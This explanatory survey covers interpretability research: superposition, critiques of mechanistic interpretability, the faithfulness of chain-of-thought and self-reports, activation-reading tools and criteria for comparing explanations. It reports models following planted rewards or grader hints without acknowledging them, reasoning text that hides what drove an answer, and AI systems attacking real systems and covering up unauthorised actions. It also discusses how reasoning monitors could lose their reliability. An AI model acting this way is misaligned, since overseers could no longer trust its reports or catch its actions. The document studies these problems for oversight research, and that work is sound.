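Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, suspected that flaws in the architecture had overloaded the later layers. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture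 while keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the improved model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, neurons in the smaller versions should have combined unrelated things. Instead, they represented broader categories. For example, one neuron represented many kinds of car.

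Language models also look more understandable than they did. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small language model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2–4%.

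Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret architectures. Knowing each neuron's function also does not explain how the neurons produce an answer together, just as a list of channels does not explain a nerve cell's pulse.

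### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objections

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistake. They say large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. They recommend a top-down approach called *representation engineering*, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can strengthen or suppress.

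Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist in this way. A mechanism's parts can be large, so a mechanistic explanation of a storm can refer to air masses rather than molecules. On this broad view, representation engineering could contribute to a mechanistic explanation because it identifies internal states and intervenes on them, and the disagreement is mostly about where to start.

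Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. Like Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact descriptions, this argument counts more against a short explanation of an entire model than against explanations of single outputs. People can also understand a subject without holding all of it in mind at once.

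They also argue that a compressed explanation omits rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. "The lender approves people who score at least 10" may be right about nearly all applicants but wrong about those with guarantors. This remains a problem even if, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, different purposes require different precision. An explanation that omits rare cases may be good enough to investigate one incident, but it can't support a guarantee that a model is safe.

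Hendrycks and Hiscott cite several disappointing results from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers found a convincing pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that seemed to perform one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

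*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is true even of some causal analyses, so intervening on a network is not enough to rule out false discoveries. The title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience, shown by a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

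Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. One check is to run the same method on an untrained network. If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism there, its result for the trained network is weak evidence of how that network works.

This record is good evidence that many methods have been unreliable, but weaker evidence that trained networks have no understandable mechanisms, because a bad method would fail whether or not such mechanisms existed. Cammarata blames part of the failure on weak tools and flaws in the early models, and his results with InceptionV1 support that explanation for at least one network. For the largest language models, the evidence so far favours the view that people can understand many of the parts, but does not show that they can understand the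 whole model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, the team had moved towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

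Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know why. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

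These reasons would apply even if researchers knew how to find complete explanations, provided that finding them took too long. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Because Lindsey's team spent years on the problem, this is evidence that current methods won't produce such an account soon, but it doesn't show that none exists.

A full record of a network's arithmetic would be complete, but nobody knows whether there is a complete explanation that people could understand. A team can stop looking for one without knowing whether it exists, and Anthropic's investigators can do their work without knowing either. To find out why a model attacked a particular system, they need to find the causes of that attack, and they may be able to do that even if they don't understand most of the network.

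## Explanations that language models give of themselves

An investigator who wants to know why a language model did something can also read what the model wrote about it. This is quicker than studying the network's internal activity, and the text is in plain language. But a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer.

### Three texts about one answer

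Suppose a loan officer describes an applicant with an irregular income to a chatbot and asks whether to approve the loan. The message ends, "My manager would refuse this one." The chatbot recommends refusal. The officer deletes the last sentence and tries again several times, and each time the chatbot recommends approval. Three kinds of text might explain the first recommendation:

- *Reasoning text*, also called a *chain of thought*, is what many models write before they answer. Here it discusses the irregular income and concludes that repayment is uncertain.
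- A *self-report* is the account a model gives when someone asks it afterwards. The chatbot again cites the income.
- An *activation-to-text tool* is a separate model that reads the numbers inside the network and describes them in words. It might write, "The user expects a refusal."

| Text | What would make it a true explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The factors it cites led to the answer, and it leaves out none that made the difference | Add something that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it, or edit the text and see whether the answer changes |
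| Self-report | The same, but it is self-knowledge only if it depends on the model's internal state and not just on the conversation | Change the internal state, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the report changes |
| Tool's description | The network's activity represents what the description says, and this representation affected the answer | Compare descriptions with known facts, and alter the representation to see whether the answer changes |

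Reasoning text can be among the causes of an answer, because the network processes what it has already written before it produces each new word. A self-report is written after the answer, so it cannot be one of the causes. The network produces it by continuing a conversation that already contains the answer, and could write a plausible reason without any access to how it reached that answer, as a stranger reading the conversation could.

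### Reasons and causes

The irregular income is a reason to refuse the loan, but the manager's opinion changed the recommendation. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that giving someone's reasons for an action was different from citing its causes. Donald Davidson argued against this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A loan officer might want to protect the bank's money and also dislike the applicant. Either would make sense of a refusal, but for Davidson, the officer's real reason is the one that caused it.

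People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their own behaviour from general ideas about what is likely to cause such behaviour, as an observer would.

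*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts a similar case from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives 95, so the reply justifies the answer, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it leaves out the lookup.

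### Whether a model did it because it wanted to

People also explain behaviour by what someone wanted, and might say that the chatbot recommended refusal because it wanted to please the officer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess program this way, because "it wants to protect its queen" is much more useful to them than the program's code. Dennett held that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

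John Searle objected that a computer only behaves *as if* it had beliefs and desires. Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any test of conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and he thought it would have no intelligence at all. Daniel Dennett replied to critics that the patterns we pick out with words like "wants" are real, and that someone who looked only at the lower-level details would miss them.

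Block's example raises a practical problem for explaining a model's behaviour, because a prediction based on what the model "wants" may be right even if something else produced the behaviour. Interventions can help identify the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number.

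Claude may have given even numbers because it wanted the reward, or the code about even numbers may just have made them more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the network's activity at one point in the prompt so that it represented even numbers as penalised. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random alteration. This supports explaining Claude's choice by the reward it represented. Saying that Claude wanted the reward is a stronger claim, because someone who wants a thing usually pursues it in varied circumstances, and the researchers describe Claude's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

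Saying that a model lied is a stronger claim still, and Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An analysis of the network found that Claude had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that it relied on this more than on the tool's result, so its report may not have been a lie about that result.

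### Hints that models use but do not mention

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning text reveals what drove an answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Their method resembles the loan officer's experiment:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
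4. Count how often its reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

They used six kinds of hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces several such hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). One is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and another is code for a grading program that accepts only A.

According to Barez and colleagues, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

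The design works because the researchers introduced one cause of the answer themselves, so they know what it is. But some answers would have switched by chance, and METR doubts that the study's correction for guessing works in every case.

### Whether reasoning text is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text is not enough to make a model interpretable. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use it treat it as if it were. For them, reasoning text is faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and complete, and they describe failures of each kind:

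- *Soundness.* A model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment.
- *Causal relevance.* Researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144.
- *Completeness.* A model uses a hint without mentioning it.

"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" (Barez et al., 2025) suggests that architecture is partly why a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, because a network computes along many paths at once while a text can follow only one. The paper still considers reasoning text useful for communication and recommends checking it with causal experiments.

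The soundness condition seems to belong to justification, not explanation. If a model reasons badly and its text accurately describes that reasoning, the text explains the answer well, even though it gives no good reason to believe the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness. But Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a chain of thought that omits a hint still helps produce the answer.

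In the loan case, the test would pair each version of the officer's message with each of the two reasoning texts. Suppose the chance of a refusal is 20% when the message lacks the manager's opinion and the model has the reasoning text it wrote for that message. Swapping in the text it wrote after seeing the opinion raises the chance to 45%. This 25-point difference is the *indirect effect*, the part of the opinion's influence that passes through the text. The *direct effect* is the change in the chance of a refusal from adding the opinion to the message while keeping the original text.

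With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three of the small models they tested first, on all three sets of questions. The reasoning text therefore influenced the models' answers, but it could still mislead. The manager's opinion may have caused the chatbot to write one-sidedly about irregular income, and that text may then have made it more likely to recommend refusal. An officer who read the text would not learn why the chatbot recommended refusal *rather than* approval, because the text leaves out the influence of the manager's opinion.

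Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of Gemma-3-4b's texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that compression makes single texts omit the hint. However, the chance of at least one mention can't fall with more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally sees only one attempt. For the two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in these models.

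### What a monitor needs

METR suggests treating a model's reasoning text as a scratchpad rather than a description of how the model thinks. If a task takes more steps than the model can complete without writing, some of those steps have to appear in the text.

To test whether models' written reasoning reveals how they reach their answers, METR gave models maths problems they could not solve, with clues to the answers. Some clues were obvious, while others took work to use, such as a note giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 cases where the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor acknowledged the clue.

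METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. A text in which the model works through the clue's arithmetic but says that the numbers came to it in a dream would meet it. The explanation would be false, but anyone monitoring the model would notice. A second model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which the first had used a clue. It correctly judged that the first model had not used one in 96.2% of the others.

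A text can therefore be useful for monitoring without being a complete or even an honest account of what caused the answer. Its usefulness depends on how common the monitored behaviour is. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, a monitor with these rates would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms.

The monitor did almost as well on obvious clues, but the problems probably made its job easier, because an unsupported correct answer to a very hard maths problem looks more suspicious than a recommendation to refuse a loan because of irregular income. METR's argument would also weaken if models learned to do more without writing out their reasoning.

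The loan officer may find the reasoning text persuasive. In the experiments on human users, explanations often made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. A text that omits the manager's opinion could increase the loan officer's reliance on the model without helping a monitor.

### Cues that arrive through tools

Models now often act as agents, reading emails, files and search results as well as the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this affects what reasoning text reveals. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which side the user favoured. The evidence came in the user's message or through a tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer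 it, for example from the user's emails.

The study used a stricter test than Anthropic's: the text had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, even though the evidence was worded identically. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

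The preference was always for one of two sides, so some answers would have matched it anyway. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. A match still shows influence less clearly than a switch to a hinted answer does. But the results suggest that when models work as agents, their reasoning text is less informative than it appears in tests that put hints in the user's message.

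### Whether models can report their internal states

Self-reports are harder to test, because researchers rarely know what state a model is in. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by creating the state. Researchers add the pattern of activity for a known concept to the network while it runs, then ask the model whether anything is unusual. In some trials, it answers yes and names the concept.

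*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four criteria for a model's introspective report on its internal state. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report. This influence has to stay inside the network, which rules out a report that the model infers from reading its own strange output. Finally, the report has to come from a representation *of* the state. If researchers add the internal pattern for "ocean" and the model starts talking about the ocean, the pattern has affected its words without the model representing that the pattern is there.

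Results from 2026 conflict on how much models can report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected added concepts at a moderate rate and never reported one when none had been added. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could tell that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and made one up. *Latent Introspection* removed the added pattern before questioning the model, so the conversation was the same with or without it. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about which concept had been added.

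Researchers can also compare a model's self-report with an outsider's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's answers tracked its own internal probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. The overview concludes that the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states is mixed.

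Even the favourable results fall far short of showing that a model can reliably answer "Why did you recommend refusal?" A model that detects an artificially strong concept might still be unable to detect the ordinary influence of a manager's opinion.

### Turning internal activity into text

A tool that reads the network directly doesn't depend on the model's ability or willingness to report its own states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, has two language models. One turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a short description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate recovery, on the theory that this requires the description to contain information about the numbers.

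The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, the tool named a historical source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. False statements did not become less common with training.

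Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that accurate recovery can't guarantee true descriptions. If the model that writes the descriptions swapped "approve" and "refuse" throughout, and the model that recovers the numbers from them swapped the words back first, the recovery would be just as accurate. But a person reading the descriptions would get every decision backwards.

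Such private codes do not seem to be the main problem in practice. Denamganaï tested the tool on two small models by asking a monitor to pick the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two claims. The score was how much better the monitor did than with irrelevant evidence, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. A language model acting as monitor scored 12% on one model and about 25% on the other when it read the tool's descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves.

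Denamganaï also tested the tool on hints. A simple statistical test of the network's activity could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the tool's descriptions never mentioned the hint. The loan example, in which the tool wrote that the user expected a refusal, may therefore overstate what such tools can do, although tools trained on larger models might do better.

Other tools let the investigator ask a specific question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activity. But a question such as whether the model expected a refusal suggests an answer, and the tool may guess. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that these answers come with no measure of confidence. They got better results by listing the possible answers in advance and having the tool score each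 one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead reconstruct the text that the network was processing and have a separate model answer questions about it, so investigators can inspect the reconstructed text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use their descriptions to suggest hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, as if the network had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. They needed this data, as well as the descriptions, to explain why Claude had learned to switch languages.

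## Criteria for choosing between rival explanations

Two research groups studied the same kind of small network, trained it on the same task and described different mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from this conflict in *Evaluating Explanations* and argue that without systematic criteria for choosing between explanations, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own tastes.

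### Two mechanisms for one task

The network receives two rearrangements of five objects in a row and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements. The network gives each one a score and picks the highest.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. They call such an assignment a *representation*. On this account, the network works as follows:

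1. It looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements, *a* and *b*.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined rearrangement, *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when *c* is *ab*.

Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the scores, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 70%.

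Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that neurons track where objects go. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to some middle place, which the network represents as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The second rearrangement moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5, and the network represents that place using the same numbering with the sign reversed. If the two places match, the numbers cancel and the object ends up in place 5. Otherwise, the network can rule out every answer that moves an object from place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such pairs of places, enough to identify any of the 120 answers. The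 sets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike are called *cosets*.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their coset account equally well. They also tested a prediction of that account. The network's neurons replace negative sums with zero, which hides some of the cases where the numbers fail to cancel. If the neurons instead kept the size of the sum and ignored its sign, the coset mechanism should work better. They made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell.

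### How far the conflict was resolved

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each found a real property of the neurons, but that neither group had fully explained how the neurons work together. The first group had not said how the network multiplies matrices, and the second had not said how it picks numbers that cancel only when they should.

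Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. Their main example has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges them as it would rearrange the five objects. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, so a complete *circuit* (a part of the network that performs a task) needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Another representation has matrices of the same size, but its smallest set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. This difference also explained why networks learn the first representation more often.

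To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation says.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
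4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must be right about all of these.

A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one, because step 3 uses the real network's weights. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so a proof is informative only if it takes less work than that.

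The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every pair. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. The new account also gave none for about half the networks, many of which turned out to deviate from it.

So the conflict is only partly resolved. All the networks have both properties that the earlier groups found, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, in networks whose neurons square their inputs, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. This helps explain one of the properties, but not how the remaining networks get their answers.

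Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism, and got similar results. An explanation gains little support from passing a test that it would also pass if it were wrong.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for mechanistic explanations identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

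Researchers tried two common strategies for explaining a neural network. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right outputs by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interventions as its steps would. With only two candidate algorithms, this produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

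Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

More than one of these explanations may be true. If a network does the same calculation in two places, an explanation that cites only one of them is incomplete rather than wrong. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But an engineer who wants to know which of two algorithms a network runs needs tests that can distinguish them.

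Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common words and vice versa, so the differences in structure did not show that the models used different mechanisms. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

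In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons. The questions took two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba". In one model, overwriting four of the 12 was enough. Across three models, overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer to 28 questions, and for 17 of these, either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough on its own. "These 12 neurons are responsible" is therefore often a poor explanation, even when the intervention works.

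### Explanatory virtues and their formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property of an explanation an *explanatory virtue* if it makes the explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must first be a valid mechanistic explanation, and the virtues then help to choose among the valid ones. The table gives the main formulas, where E is the explanation, x is the set of observations it was built to explain, and y is a set of new observations.

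| Virtue | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x given E) | How probable E makes the known observations |
| Precision | Expected value of log P(x given E) | How narrowly E's predictions are concentrated |
| Co-explanation | log P(x given E) − the sum of log P(each observation given E) | How far E links the known observations together |
| Unification | Expected value of co-explanation | How far E would link possible observations |
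| Fruitfulness | P(y given E) | How probable E makes new observations |
| Parsimony | Number of entities in E | Simplicity |
| Conciseness | Length of E in bits | Simplicity |
| Complexity | Length of the shortest program that generates E | Simplicity |

Lower numbers are better on the three measures of simplicity. The full list also includes consistency, falsifiability and appeal to general laws, the last of which resembles Hempel's account of explanation.

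Suppose we explain a lender's recent decisions only by saying that its threshold has probably risen. Under this explanation, each of two similar applicants has a 0.5 probability of refusal, and the probability that the lender refuses both is 0.4. If the decisions were independent, the joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. It is positive because the explanation traces both refusals to the same threshold.

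The formula gives no credit to an explanation that leaves no uncertainty, because it measures how far an explanation connects uncertain observations to one another. The lender's full rule makes every decision certain once we know the applicant's figures, so each probability is 1, the joint probability is 1, and co-explanation is log₂(1/1) = 0. Unification is also zero, even though the rule is short and covers every decision, which is what Kitcher meant by unification.

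*Hard-to-varyness* comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace Demeter with another god and make the same predictions. If we changed the tilt of the Earth's axis in the modern explanation, the predictions would change too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

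log P(x given E) − *k*(E)

where *k* is a measure of complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the balance of accuracy and simplicity. But swapping one god for another leaves both terms about the same, so the myth could be at a maximum if ties count. To exclude it, the definition has to require that every small edit makes the explanation worse.

### Rating four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods:

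| Method | How it works | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups similar inputs or internal states and treats a typical member as standing for the group | Testable, and as simple as the user likes | Doesn't trace causes, and may fail on unusual cases |
| Sparse autoencoders | Describe internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list | Testable, and use the same list for all activity in a layer | Some features hardly affect the output, so they are easy to vary |
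| Circuit analysis | Finds the parts that perform a task and checks them by intervention | Traces causes and predicts the effects of interventions | Treats each task separately and rarely finds general laws |
| Compact proofs | Turn an explanation into a guarantee | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to apply them to large models |

They find compact proofs the most promising, because a strong guarantee from a short proof generally requires an accurate, simple account of the network's mechanism. The comparison is uneven because compact proofs evaluate explanations that other methods have found. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements that used compact proofs.

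An earlier study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), applied the method to small networks that find the largest of several numbers. Better explanations gave stronger guarantees, but small errors that follow no pattern add up and weaken the guarantee, and the proofs led to no new insights about the networks. A weak guarantee is also poor evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

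### Explanations as testable predictions

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that doesn't require access to a network's weights. The paper defines an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, and the hypothesis must predict the model's outputs. A good explanation is open to criticism, hard to vary and independent of its proposer's authority. For example, "it distinguishes meadows from deserts" may be a good explanation of a model meant to tell cows from camels, and anyone can test it with a picture of a cow in a desert.

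Schirris and colleagues applied this to a model that uses images of tissue to estimate the risk from bowel cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that the model gives higher scores to aggressive tumours and to tumour cells mixed with fat cells, and lower scores to healthy-looking tissue and immune cells. They moved a small window across the images so that one feature at a time came into view. Fat cells next to a tumour raised the score, as predicted. Contrary to the explanation, healthy glands also raised it, as did immune cells in at least one place.

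They then gave GPT-4o an explanation and a description of each image patch, and asked it to predict whether the model's score was high or low. In the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Explanation | All 132 patches | The 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
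| Tumour cells raise it, and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test identified the bad explanations but could not show whether the short explanation or the detailed one was better. If we have to choose on this evidence, the short one is preferable because it is simpler, although the result for immune cells counts against both. An explanation can fail in particular cases and still predict most outputs.

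This test measures only behavioural faithfulness, so it could not distinguish two programs that reach the same decisions by different steps. The interventions and proofs used on the rearrangement networks can help distinguish them, but they are harder to carry out.

### Whether virtues are signs of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that virtues make an explanation more likely to be true, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the arguments. Van Fraassen held that virtues such as simplicity are reasons to use a theory, but not reasons to believe it. He also objected that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. For example, a researcher studying the rearrangement networks in early 2024 who carefully weighed the matrix account against the coset account would have chosen an incomplete explanation either way, because nobody had yet proposed a better one.

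The virtues also differ in how they relate to truth. Fruitfulness is the best sign of truth, since a false explanation is less likely to predict new observations correctly. Precision by itself makes an explanation *less* likely to be true. If "the lender refuses people who score below 10" is true, then "the lender refuses people with low scores" must be true as well, but the second could be true even if the first is false. Precision is valuable because it makes an explanation easier to refute, and an explanation gains support by surviving attempts to refute it.

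Simplicity is the hardest criterion to apply. A theorem by He and colleagues gives us reason to expect simple structure in one kind of network, those that combine rearrangements, but training doesn't always produce the simplest mechanism. Four neurons were enough to change the answer about *The Lion King*, but Yavuz found that the effect grew as more neurons were included. An explanation that cited only those four would be simpler but would leave out neurons that matter.

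### When simplicity measures and virtues conflict

The measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes a network's state with three features from a list of a million, and another uses five features from a list of a thousand. The first description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features, but the second is more concise. Picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits and one from a thousand takes about 10, so the first description takes about 60 bits and the second about 50. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features helped with several problems, including unwanted feature splitting.

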